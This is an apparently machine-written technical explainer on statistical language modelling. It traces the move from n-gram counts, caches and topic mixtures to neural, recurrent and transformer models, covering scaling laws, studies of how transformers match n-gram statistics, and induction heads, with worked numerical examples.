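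### Why counts stop improving after a few words

With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, an 8-gram model of TinyStories has 8,192⁷, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷, possible seven-token contexts, but the corpus has only 529 million tokens. Das and colleagues found that 60% of its 8-grams occur only once. Since smoothed models fall back on shorter contexts, each added token of context changes fewer predictions as n grows, and those changes are based on less data.

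The underlying problem is that counting requires an exact match. In the sentence about Anna's keys, only "keys" determines the form of the verb, but a 9-gram count applies only if all eight preceding words are the same, so "The keys that Tom left on the hall table were" doesn't add to that count. A neural network can learn from both sentences that a plural subject goes with "were".

Cagnetta and colleagues estimate how much text a network needs to use longer contexts. A link between two tokens is usable once it stands out from the random variation in the sample. That variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of text, and in TinyStories the strength of the links is inversely proportional to distance to the power 0.88. Doubling the useful context therefore takes 2¹·⁷⁶, or about 3.4, times as much text. By contrast, each token added to the context in a table of counts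 can multiply the number of contexts by the vocabulary size. The network experiments reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, so the 3.4-fold estimate may not hold for the much longer contexts of commercial models.

An older experiment with letters shows how little a counting model gets from earlier words. Schürmann and Grassberger (2007), in *The predictability of letters in written english*, built a model with contexts of varying length from 4 million letters of Shakespeare and, separately, of mixed modern English. It needed about 3.8 bits for the first letter of a word, slightly fewer than the 4.1 bits needed without any context, but only about 0.7 bits for the fifth. When they shuffled the words at random and repeated the test, the average of 2.0 bits per letter rose by only 0.1. Part of the reason is that the corpus, at about 700,000 words, was too small for the model to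 learn much about which words go together. Shannon's reader, with 100 letters of context, needed at most 1.3 bits per letter.

### Testing grammar and stories

Average loss doesn't show which predictions fail, so researchers also test particular skills. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 pairs of sentences generated from templates. The sentences in each pair differ slightly and only one is acceptable, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. The models tested include a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news text and an LSTM, a neural network that processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

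| Percent correct | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| "Many girls insulted themselves / herself" | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| "That chair / that chairs" | 70.0 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject and verb | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Words such as "ever", which usually need a negative | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |

The 5-gram model did best, at 79.5%, on irregular verb forms such as "broke" and "broken", where the deciding words are usually next to each other. Its score on pairs like "that man / that men" fell by 35 points when an adjective was added, as in "that nice man", while the neural models' scores fell by 3 to 5 points. A 5-gram window easily covers "that nice man", but the phrase is much rarer than "that man", so the drop came from data sparsity rather than the short window.

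Neural models also had trouble with distance. In "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", the singular "Cheryl" stands between the plural subject and its verb. Nouns like this lowered GPT-2's score by 22 points and the LSTM's by 20.

BLiMP probably understates how much a short window misses, because its sentences are short. They average under ten tokens, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with implausible meanings and little variety in structure. The models were also trained on different texts, so their scores do not isolate the effect of model design.

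Paperno and colleagues built LAMBADA to test how well models use longer contexts. It has 10,022 passages from novels, averaging about 75 tokens, and the task is to predict the last word of each. A passage was included only if two people in a row guessed the word from the whole passage and up to ten others, with three guesses each, all failed when they saw only the final sentence. About one candidate passage in 25 met these conditions. In more than 80% of the included passages, the missing word appears earlier in the passage, and nearly half of the missing words are names.

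An n-gram model trained on 203 million words of other novels correctly predicted the last word of only 0.1% of LAMBADA passages. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage would have scored 7.3%. The n-gram model did reasonably well on ordinary passages from the same novels, scoring 19.1% compared with 21.9% for an LSTM, which scored 0% on LAMBADA. These failures are partly by design, because Paperno and colleagues removed every passage whose last word was reasonably probable under any of four simple language models, including a 4-gram model.

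Both sets of scores are now out of date. GPT-2 had 774 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has more than 500 times as many. GPT-3 reached 86% on LAMBADA in 2020 with a few solved examples in its context. A 75-token passage is also short for the models Scheibner and colleagues tested, whose predictions were still improving after about 2,000 tokens.

### Repairs within the counting tradition

Long before these tests, speech researchers tried to add distant words to n-gram models without counting longer sequences. The simplest repair is the cache model, which Roland Kuhn and Renato De Mori proposed in 1990. It raises the probability of words that occurred recently:

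P(w | h) = (1 − λ) × P_n-gram(w | h) + λ × (occurrences of w in the last K words) / K

Suppose an n-gram model gives "Gabriel" a probability of 0.00001, and the name occurs once in the last 50 words. With λ = 0.1, the cache adds 0.1 × 1/50 = 0.002, which makes the name about 200 times as likely. But it adds the same amount to "Heather" and "Flannery", and more to "said", which occurs several times.

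On LAMBADA, a cache cut the n-gram model's perplexity from 3,125 to 768 and moved the right word's typical rank from 993rd to 87th, but accuracy stayed at 0.1%. On ordinary passages, perplexity only fell from 285 to 270. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii's measurements help explain why a cache works. They measured the gaps between the rarest words in a text and found that these words cluster, over about 1,000 words in Shakespeare and about 100 in the *Wall Street Journal*.

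Trigger pairs, such as "loan" and "bank", extend the idea from repeated words to related ones. Rosenfeld's maximum entropy model combines many such clues in one formula:

P(w | h) = exp(Σ λᵢ × fᵢ(h, w)) / Z(h)

Each fᵢ is 1 if its clue applies and 0 otherwise. One clue might be that "loan" occurs in the history h and that w is "bank". If its weight λᵢ is 1.1, the clue multiplies the score of "bank" by about 3. The words between "loan" and "bank" don't matter, so one weight covers every sentence in which the pair occurs. Z(h) is the sum of the scores of all words, and dividing each score by it gives a probability. These models were slow because computing Z(h) requires scoring the entire vocabulary for each new context.

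A topic mixture uses the general subject of a text instead of particular words. Researchers sort the corpus into topics, estimate an n-gram model for each, and weight the models by how well they fit the text so far:

P(w | h) = Σ P(topic | text so far) × P_topic(w | h)

Rukmini Iyer and Mari Ostendorf reported in 1999 that a mixture of n-gram models for different topics lowered perplexity on business news by 21%, though it improved speech recognition by only 3% to 4%. Once the topic is clear, more text helps such a mixture little, so its bits per character should level off. Scheibner and colleagues point out that a shared theme could explain their steadily falling curves only if text on a fixed theme carried less than half a bit per character, or a few bits per word. An n-gram model for one topic needs far more bits than that.

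Caches, triggers and topics all ignore word order, so none of them helps predict "were" after "The keys that Anna left on the kitchen table". Ciprian Chelba and Jelinek, and later Brian Roark, addressed this with models that parse the sentence as they go. A parser groups those words into one phrase whose main word is "keys", so the model can predict the verb from "keys" instead of from "kitchen table". Since the beginning of a sentence often allows several analyses, the model has to keep many partial trees and add up their predictions, which makes it slow. In Roark's 2001 tests on the *Wall Street Journal*, a trigram model had a perplexity of 167, the parsing model 152, and a mixture of the two 137. The gain from mixing suggests that the parser still missed some of what plain word sequences captured. These models also did not carry a name like "Gabriel" from one sentence to the next, because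 each tree covered a single sentence.

Tree-grams also combine words in a hierarchy, but they are given no information about which words belong together. Das and colleagues tried seven fixed tree shapes, and all reached nearly the same loss. They then let the network learn which of 36,720 shapes to use. It concentrated on a few, but two training runs that differed only in their random starting point shared none of their 100 most-used shapes. If the network were rediscovering English grammar, the two runs would probably have shared some.

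## What did neural networks change, and what did they keep?

Like an n-gram model, a neural language model gives each possible next token a probability. The training objective also carried over. An n-gram model's probabilities come from counting and dividing, with no explicit minimisation, but they are exactly the n-gram probabilities that minimise cross-entropy on the training text. Neural networks minimise the same loss approximately.

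### Why counting minimises cross-entropy

Suppose a model can have any probabilities q(w | h) for the words w that may follow a context h. Its cross-entropy on a corpus of k tokens is

−(1/k) × Σ c(h w) × log₂ q(w | h)

where the sum runs over every context and every next word. Each context has its own group of terms, so we can minimise the groups one at a time. Let r(w) be the count ratio c(h w)/c(h). The group for h is then c(h) times the left side of this equation:

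−Σ r(w) × log₂ q(w | h) = −Σ r(w) × log₂ r(w) + Σ r(w) × log₂ [r(w) / q(w | h)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the counts, which no choice of q can change. The second sum can't be negative. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only when x = 1. So Σ r × ln(q/r) is at most Σ r × (q/r − 1) = Σ q − Σ r, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. Turning the fraction over changes the sign, so the second sum is at least zero. It is zero only if q(w | h) = r(w) for every word, so the best possible probability is the count ratio.

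Hanada uses the example of a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 throws. A heads probability of 0.85 makes this result most likely. The same holds for a context that occurs 20 times and is followed by the same word 17 times. Giving that word a probability of 0.85 results in an average loss of 0.61 bits per occurrence of the context, compared with 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.71 bits for 0.95.

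A neural network reaches its probabilities by a different route. Its last step, the softmax, turns a score y for each word into a probability:

P(w | h) = exp(y_w) / Σ exp(y_v)

Each time a context occurs in training, the algorithm pushes the score of every word j up or down in proportion to a difference. The difference is 1 − P(j | h) if j was the actual next word and −P(j | h) if it was not. Over all occurrences of the context, these pushes add up to c(h j) − c(h) × P(j | h), which is zero when P(j | h) equals the count ratio. If every context had scores of its own, training would lead to the raw n-gram table, zeros included. GPT models have the same objective in pretraining, as *Language Models* points out. (BERT, a Google model of 2018, is a well-known exception. It fills in hidden words using the text on both sides.)

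An n-gram table has a separate row for each context, so changing one row leaves the others alone. A neural network uses the same parameters to compute the probabilities for all contexts, so a change made for one context also affects others. The network therefore can't match every ratio of counts in its corpus and doesn't end up reproducing the raw table. This is an advantage for long contexts, since most of them occur only once.

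### Embeddings in place of counts

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, kept the Markov assumption and replaced the table. One of their networks predicts the next word from the previous four, like a 5-gram model, with a vocabulary of 16,383 words:

1. Look up the embedding of each of the four words, a list of 60 numbers. A word has the same embedding wherever it stands in the window.
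2. Join the four lists into a single list x of 240 numbers.
3. Calculate 50 intermediate numbers, a = tanh(d + Hx). Each starts as a weighted sum of the 240 inputs, and the tanh function squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1.
4. Calculate a score for every word in the vocabulary, y = b + Wx + Ua.
5. Apply the softmax.

The letters d, H, b, W and U stand for lists and tables of parameters. Together with the embeddings, they contain about 5.8 million numbers, whereas a full 5-gram table would have about 10²¹ entries. The parameters, including the embeddings, start at random values and training adjusts them all, so nobody decides what the 60 numbers in each embedding stand for.

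The paper's example is the sentence "The cat is walking in the bedroom". If "cat" and "dog" have similar embeddings, and so do "walking" and "running", training on this sentence also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room". This happens because a small change in the embeddings makes only a small change in the predicted probabilities.

We can follow this in a minimal network that uses the five words of the toy corpus. It has one word of context, an embedding of one number and no intermediate step, so a next word's score is its weight times the embedding of the context word. We set the embeddings to 1 for "cat", 0.9 for "dog" and −1 for "the", and start all the weights at zero, so every word has a probability of 0.2 in every context. We then train on one occurrence of "cat ran" with a step size of 1. The weight of "ran" rises by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the other four weights each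 fall by 0.2.

| Context | Embedding | P(ran) before | P(ran) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| dog | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| the | −1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Training on "cat ran" has made "dog ran" almost as probable, even though "dog ran" never occurred. In a table of counts, an occurrence of "cat ran" would change only the row for "cat". Later training steps also move each word's embedding towards the weights of the words that followed it. Because "sat" follows both "cat" and "dog", their embeddings move in similar directions. The two words can still differ in other respects, unlike words in the same class of a class-based model.

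Bengio and colleagues trained on 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, a collection of mixed English prose:

| Model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Smoothed trigram | 336 |
| Kneser–Ney trigram | 323 |
| Kneser–Ney 5-gram | 321 |
| Best class-based model | 312 |
| Network with four words of context | 268 |
| A similar network averaged with the smoothed trigram | 252 |

On the training text the smoothed trigram did better, with a perplexity of 31 against 182 for the network that scored 268 on the test text. The trigram matched the corpus's own ratios much more closely but predicted new text worse. The network also gained more from extra context. Going from two words of context to four lowered a smaller network's perplexity from 293 to 279, while Kneser–Ney improved by two points. Combining a network with the trigram still helped, as the last row of the table shows. A similar network alone scored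 276, and Bengio and colleagues concluded that networks and trigrams make errors in different places.

The neural network's lead over n-gram models shrank with more text. On 14 million words of Associated Press news, the mixture of network and trigram had a perplexity of 109, compared with 117 for a Kneser–Ney 5-gram. The network took three weeks to train on 40 processors. Almost all the computation went into scoring each of the 17,964 words in the vocabulary at every step, which an n-gram model never has to do.

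### Recurrent networks

Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, got rid of the fixed window, which in networks like Bengio's usually covered five to ten words. Their network processes the text one word at a time and keeps a list of 30 to 500 numbers, called the state:

s(t) = f(A × w(t) + B × s(t−1))

P(next word) = softmax(C × s(t))

Here w(t) represents the current word, A, B and C are tables of parameters, and f maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Each state depends on the one before it, so the prediction depends on every word so far and there is no n to choose. What the state contains is learned in training, rather than chosen by the designer as in a Markov model.

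The networks did well with little training text. Mikolov and colleagues trained on 6.4 million words of newspaper text and tested on *Wall Street Journal* recordings. A Kneser–Ney 5-gram model had a perplexity of 221, and the best single network had 171. Mixing three networks with the 5-gram model lowered perplexity to 121 when the networks kept training on the test text as they processed it, and the share of misrecognised words fell from 13.5% to 11.1%. The advantage grew with more training text. Compared with the 5-gram model alone, mixing in one network lowered perplexity by 19% with 200,000 words and by 29% with 6.4 million.

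In a harder test on recorded meetings, a network trained on 5.4 million words of transcribed speech got 24.2% of words wrong, almost the same as the 24.1% for an n-gram model trained on more than a billion words. The network did so well partly because its training text was a better match for the test, but a 5-gram model trained on the same 5.4 million words got 25.7% wrong.

In practice, these networks still lost much of the information from distant words. Mikolov and colleagues found that cache models improved even their best networks, and they doubted that simple recurrent networks could capture long contexts. One reason is that a word's influence has to pass through every state between it and the prediction. If each step passes on 80% of that influence, about 1% remains after 20 words and about 0.001% after 50. Training corrections travel back along the same path and shrink at the same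 rate, so the parameters hardly adjust to distant words.

The LSTM, invented in 1997, eases the problem with a separate memory and a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at each step. When the gate for a stored number is close to 1, the number passes to the next step almost unchanged. But the model still has to fit everything it uses from the earlier text into a state of fixed size. It also has to process the words in order, which makes training slow on hardware designed to do many calculations at once.

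### Attention

The transformer keeps the numbers for every token in its context instead of folding them into one state. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed it for translation. Within four years it was the basis of nearly all large language models. Its central operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

The network calculates a query, a key and a value for each token, which are lists of numbers based on the token's current representation. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query, number by number, with the key of each token up to and including that one, and adds up the products to get one score per key. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the lists, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. The update is the weighted average of the values. The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and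 values of all the tokens, so one matrix calculation updates all the tokens.

After the three tokens "Keys from Anna", the verb should be "were" rather than "was". To predict the verb, the network updates the last token, "Anna". The numbers below are invented, and the lists have length 4, so √d is 2. The query of "Anna" is (2, 1, 0, 0). Each value is also a list, but the table shows only one entry of each, which is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one.

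| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value (one entry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.84 | 1 |
| from | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Anna | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | −1 |

The weighted average is 0.84 − 0.11 = 0.73, so the update is mostly plural even though the nearest noun is singular. If the final step gives "were" a score of twice this number and "was" the negative of that score, "were" is about 18 times as probable as "was".

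This calculation does not use the distance between "Keys" and "Anna". With 500 words between them, the network would still compare the two directly in one step, while a recurrent network would need 500. But the extra words would reduce the weight of "Keys". If each of the 500 had a score of 0, that weight would drop from 0.84 to 0.04, and the score of "Keys" would have to rise from 3 to 7.9 to restore it. Averaging over many tokens also blurs the result. To counter this, Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention calculations side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values.

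Three further details make the design work. Dividing by √d prevents long lists from producing very large scores, which would put nearly all the weight on one token, so that training could barely adjust the network. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network adds numbers that encode each token's position. In a language model, every token after the current one gets a score of minus infinity and so a weight of zero. The network can then be trained to predict every word of a passage at once without using the words it is meant to predict, whereas a recurrent network must process the words one at a time.

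The number of comparisons a transformer makes grows with the square of the length of the text. In practice, as *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (2021) points out, it works only on the latest N tokens. This brought back a fixed window, though a far longer one than any n-gram model had. The extra length helps. In *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, Baevski and Auli (2018) trained transformers on Wikipedia articles and got a perplexity of 20.5 with blocks of 512 tokens, and 18.7 with blocks of 3,072, of which the first 2,560 served only as context.

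### One benchmark, from counts to transformers

Results on different texts are hard to compare, but one benchmark has been used for both n-gram and neural models. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced about 0.8 billion words of news text with a vocabulary of 793,471 words and a fixed test set of 159,658 words.

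| Model | Year | Perplexity | Bits per word | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser–Ney 5-gram | 2013 | 67.6 | 6.1 | 1.8 billion |
| Kneser–Ney 8-gram | 2014 | 62.9 | 6.0 | – |
| Recurrent network with 9-gram features | 2013 | 51.3 | 5.7 | 20 billion |
| LSTM | 2016 | 30.0 | 4.9 | 1.0 billion |
| Transformer | 2018 | 25.2 | 4.7 | 0.33 billion |
| Larger transformer | 2018 | 23.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 billion |
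| Transformer-XL | 2019 | 21.8 | 4.4 | 0.8 billion |

Counting longer word sequences barely helped n-gram models. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) reports that Kneser–Ney's perplexity fell only from 64.3 with six-word sequences to 63.2 with seven and 62.9 with eight, while Katz backoff got worse with each added word.

Chelba and colleagues' best single model in 2013 combined a recurrent network with an older kind of model, a maximum entropy model that used sequences of up to nine words. Mixing all their models lowered the perplexity to 43.8, with 61% of the weight on the largest recurrent network and 6% on the Kneser–Ney model.

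Then Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, reached a perplexity of 30.0 with an LSTM that trained for three weeks on 32 graphics processors. It beat the 5-gram model on words of every frequency, and by the widest margin on rare ones, for which the 5-gram model had the least data. Adding the 5-gram model to a mixture of ten LSTMs still lowered the perplexity slightly, from 26.1 to 25.1.

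A single transformer then matched the mixtures. Baevski and Auli's largest model scored 23.0, and *H-Transformer-1D* (2021) reports 20.25 for a variant that approximates the attention between distant tokens. The training setup may explain part of that last gain, since the paper's ordinary transformer scored 24.8 with 144 million parameters, better than Baevski and Auli's model with 331 million.

Long-range memory explains little of this progress. The sentences in Chelba and colleagues' dataset are in random order, so no model can use earlier sentences to predict the current one, and *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) found that 95% of the training sentences are shorter than 256 bytes, or roughly 50 words. The neural networks cut perplexity by two thirds mainly by making better use of a few dozen words, which suggests that data sparsity had hurt n-gram models more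 on this text than their short window had.

The benchmark has become outdated. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, objected that it rewards imitation of old news articles and that scores on it get worse as models train on later text. Researchers still use it in 2026 for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of predicting it from left to right. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a "generative perplexity" of 66.7 for an ordinary transformer, which is the perplexity GPT-2 has on text the transformer generated. This measures something different from the 5-gram model's 2013 score, although the two numbers are almost the same.

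### Loss as a power law

In Baevski and Auli's experiments, perplexity fell from 25.2 to 23.9 to 23.0 as the transformer grew from 331 million to 465 million to just over a billion parameters. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that such gains follow a regular curve. When neither text nor training time was limited, a transformer's loss was proportional to its number of parameters to the power −0.076. When only text was limited, the loss was proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −0.095. Doubling the parameters thus lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text lowers it by about 6%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times the parameters or 1,500 times the text. Kaplan's group also compared LSTMs with transformers of the same size and found that the LSTMs did equally well on the first tokens of a passage but worse on later ones.

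Later work corrected the practical advice more than the basic finding. Kaplan's group had recommended spending most additional computing power on larger models, so that ten times the computation would go into a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. Their formula, for N parameters and D tokens, gives the loss in nats per token:

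loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and the company's formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for it. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, needed about the same computation. The formula predicts a lower loss for it, 1.94, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher. In 2024 Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the disagreement with DeepMind's results to Kaplan's group having left embeddings out of the parameter count, an omission that matters most in small models. The same year, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the DeepMind formula and got a constant of about 1.8 instead of 1.69.

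The constant is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, so it is an estimate of the entropy of the training text for models of this kind. Kaplan's formula has no such constant, so it can't hold indefinitely. Neither formula is guaranteed to hold, and OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 fell faster than such curves would suggest.

N-gram tables improve differently, because their size depends on their training text. A 5-gram model of the One Billion Word corpus has 1.1 billion n-grams because the corpus contains that many different ones, and a 5-gram table cannot grow further without more text. When Chelba and colleagues cut their Katz backoff model to 15 million n-grams, its perplexity rose from 79.9 to 128. More text helps only until the counts for a given n are reliable, and a larger n then makes them sparse again.

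## Do large language models reproduce n-gram statistics?

A neural network uses the same parameters for every context, so it can't match all the n-gram counts of its corpus. One way to measure how closely it follows them is to compare a trained model's predictions with those of simple counting rules.

### Matching predictions to rules

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used rules that are more flexible than a plain n-gram model and can keep, drop or ignore each of the last seven tokens. If the context is "the tired dog", keeping all three tokens gives an ordinary 4-gram rule. Dropping "tired" gives a rule that counts what follows "the dog". Ignoring "tired" leaves its place open to any token:

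R(slept | the tired dog) = count(the □ dog slept) / count(the □ dog)

The box stands for any single token. Suppose "the tired dog" occurs only once in the corpus, followed by "barked". The 4-gram rule gives "slept" a probability of zero. But if "the old dog", "the brown dog" and similar phrases occur 200 times in all, 20 of them before "slept", the rule that ignores "tired" gives "slept" a probability of 0.1. Nguyen chose these three operations as rough counterparts of what attention can do with a token.

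With up to seven tokens of context, there are several hundred such rules. For each prediction by a transformer, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both gave the same token the highest probability. One transformer had 160 million parameters and was trained on the children's stories in TinyStories, and another had 1.4 billion and was trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how often the top tokens matched on held-out text.

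| Rules allowed | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Always the longest match in the corpus (stupid backoff) | 57% | 44% |
| Best plain n-gram for each prediction | 65% | 53% |
| Best rule that keeps or drops tokens | 71% | 59% |
| Best rule that keeps, drops or ignores tokens | 79% | 68% |

By comparison, the transformers' top prediction was the actual next token 70% of the time on the stories and 55% on Wikipedia. In one story, "Roxy loved to" is followed by "climb", but the transformer predicted "play". The best rule also predicted "play", based on a full stop, any token in place of the name, and then "loved to".

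Except in the first row, Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, which inflates the scores because a large enough set of rules will nearly always contain one that agrees. For example, a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its token a probability of 1, would always contain a match. Nguyen therefore also measured how much probability would have to move to turn the best rule's distribution into the transformer's. As the rules' context grew from one token to seven, this share fell from 74% to 27% on the stories and from 77% to 39% on Wikipedia, so the longer rules do fit better, though still imperfectly.

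Nguyen says the rules describe the transformer but don't explain it. We can describe a prediction by finding a rule that fits it after the fact, but to explain it we would need to know in advance which rule the model will follow in a given context, and why. Stupid backoff is the only method in the table that chooses its rule in advance, and it has the lowest scores.

Nguyen trained the same model five times on the same stories in different orders, then tested the five models on about 6,000 seven-token contexts to find out which predictions the rules describe well. When the models gave similar probabilities, some plain n-gram rule was usually close to them, even if the context was rare in the corpus. When they disagreed, no single rule could be close to all five. The frequency of a context was a less reliable guide to how well a rule would fit. Predictions for very frequent contexts tended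 towards those contexts' count ratios, as the training objective would suggest, but the match varied widely for less frequent contexts.

When Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the stories for too long, it began to memorise them, and its loss on held-out text rose. Its loss also rose on training passages cut down to their last few tokens, because memorising long passages had displaced the statistics of short ones. A developer could use the loss on these shortened passages to decide when to stop training, without setting any text aside.

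### Short contexts first

Early in training, a model's predictions resemble word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and later the probabilities of longer n-grams. Tyler Chang and colleagues found this order in 2024 in five training runs of a small GPT-2 model. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen tested whether this order holds more widely.

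Michaelov and colleagues used 1,418 saved copies of models from different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on either The Pile, a mixed collection, or OpenWebText, a set of web pages. They included transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models, a modern kind of recurrent network. The researchers tested them on about 78,000 words in sentences that none of the models had trained on. For each word, they compared the model's log-probability with n-gram log-probabilities for n from 1 to 5, based on counts from the model's own training corpus.

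In all the models, the correlation with single-word frequencies peaked first, followed by the correlations with longer n-grams in order of length. The study also found that as the predictions moved towards longer n-grams, they moved away from shorter ones, and further away in larger models. The predictions of Transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models trained on the same text in the same order had a correlation of at least 0.93 from the 80th training step on. This suggests that the order of the peaks comes from the task of predicting the next word and not from attention.

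A likely reason for the order is that a bigram probability can be split into a word's overall frequency and a correction for the previous word:

log P(w | v) = log P(w) + log [P(w | v) / P(w)]

In the toy corpus, "cat" makes up two of the nine words, so its log-probability is −2.17 bits. After "the", its probability is 2/3, which is a log-probability of −0.58 bits, so the correction is 1.58 bits. Every token in the training text helps the model learn word frequencies, but only the tokens that follow "the" help it learn the corrections for "the". *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends the split to trigrams by adding a correction for the word before that, and uses the parts to track a model's learning at 19 points in training.

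Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from three measures: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. Together, these explained up to 98% of the variation early in training, when the models had learned little more than word frequencies. The share later fell, most of all in the largest models, but stayed above half. By then the largest models were already outscoring smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so their progress probably depended on patterns that the three measures miss. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram figures alone would predict.

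These correlations do not show that a model stores or computes n-gram statistics. English text follows those statistics, so the predictions of any good predictor of English, including the reader in Shannon's guessing experiments, will correlate with them. Stronger evidence has to come from examining the network's internal workings.

### Bigrams inside the network

A transformer with no layers can only multiply the current token's embedding by a table of output weights to score the possible next tokens. No information from earlier tokens reaches the prediction, so the model can at best learn bigram probabilities. The minimal network that learned "cat ran" in the previous section was of this kind. According to *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, notes on a 2021 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, larger transformers keep this direct path from embedding to output,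 which can hold bigram statistics that the layers do not handle.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for a bigram model inside transformers with up to a billion parameters. They left the trained parameters unchanged and used an algorithm to choose which ones to set to zero, so that the remaining network's predictions would be as close as possible to bigram probabilities. The match stopped improving once about 10 million parameters were kept, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, which has a billion parameters, keeping only 0.17% of them was enough for a correlation of 0.96 with bigram surprisals, compared with 0.63 for the full model.

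Such a search can find a rough bigram model even in an untrained network, so its success alone proves little. Chang and Bergen therefore also removed only the bigram parameters, and the model's output became repetitions of a single common token. Removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. The bigram parameters were easiest to find around training step 4,000 of 143,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were most like bigrams. They were still there at the end of training. The model still depended on these parameters after its predictions had moved beyond bigrams.

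Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied individual neurons, the units that a transformer's layers contain alongside attention. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, they ran more than 5 million tokens through Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters, and recorded which neurons became active. In the first half of the network, some neurons responded to just one token or a few closely related ones, regardless of the text before them. The largest model had 5,351 of these. One responds to "weather" and its capitalised forms, and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" as next tokens, much like the "weather" row of a bigram table. It also lowers the score of "weather" itself, and over 80% of these neurons similarly lower the scores of the tokens that activate them. Other neurons respond to particular bigrams and trigrams, and larger models had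 more of them.

### Induction heads

A transformer can also pick up statistics from its input text, including those of word pairs that never occurred in its training corpus. The best-known mechanism is the induction head, which Elhage et al. described in 2021. A head is one of the parallel attention calculations in each layer.

Suppose the text reads "Marta Quill opened the shop. At noon Marta", and each word is one token. The next word is likely to be "Quill". A transformer can work this out in two layers:

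1. In the first layer, a head at each token attends to the token just before it and adds a record of that token. The numbers for "Quill" now also contain the information that "Marta" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the final "Marta" produces a query that matches any token preceded by "Marta". The key for "Quill" fits, so "Quill" gets most of the attention weight.
3. The head copies the identity of "Quill" into the numbers for the final token, which raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

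One layer is not enough for this, because the model's representation of "Quill" would not yet contain information about the word before it. A cache model would also raise the probability of "Quill", but everywhere in the text, whereas an induction head raises it only after "Marta".

If "Quill" had followed "Marta" seven times out of ten, a good prediction should reflect that proportion. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers learn to estimate such proportions. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains with two or three states, much like Markov's chain of vowels and consonants. Each sequence came from a new chain with random transition probabilities, so the network could not memorise a fixed table and had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence so far.

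For a chain with k states, the best estimate of the chance that j follows i is

P(j | i) = (count(i j) + 1) / (count(i) + k)

where count(i) is the number of times i has already been followed by another state. This is add-one smoothing. It works badly for English, but it is the right answer here because Edelman and colleagues drew the transition probabilities uniformly at random. In the sequence A B A A B A, two of the three transitions from A lead to B, so the probability that B comes next is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. A network that used only the frequencies of the two states would instead favour A, which makes up four of the six symbols.

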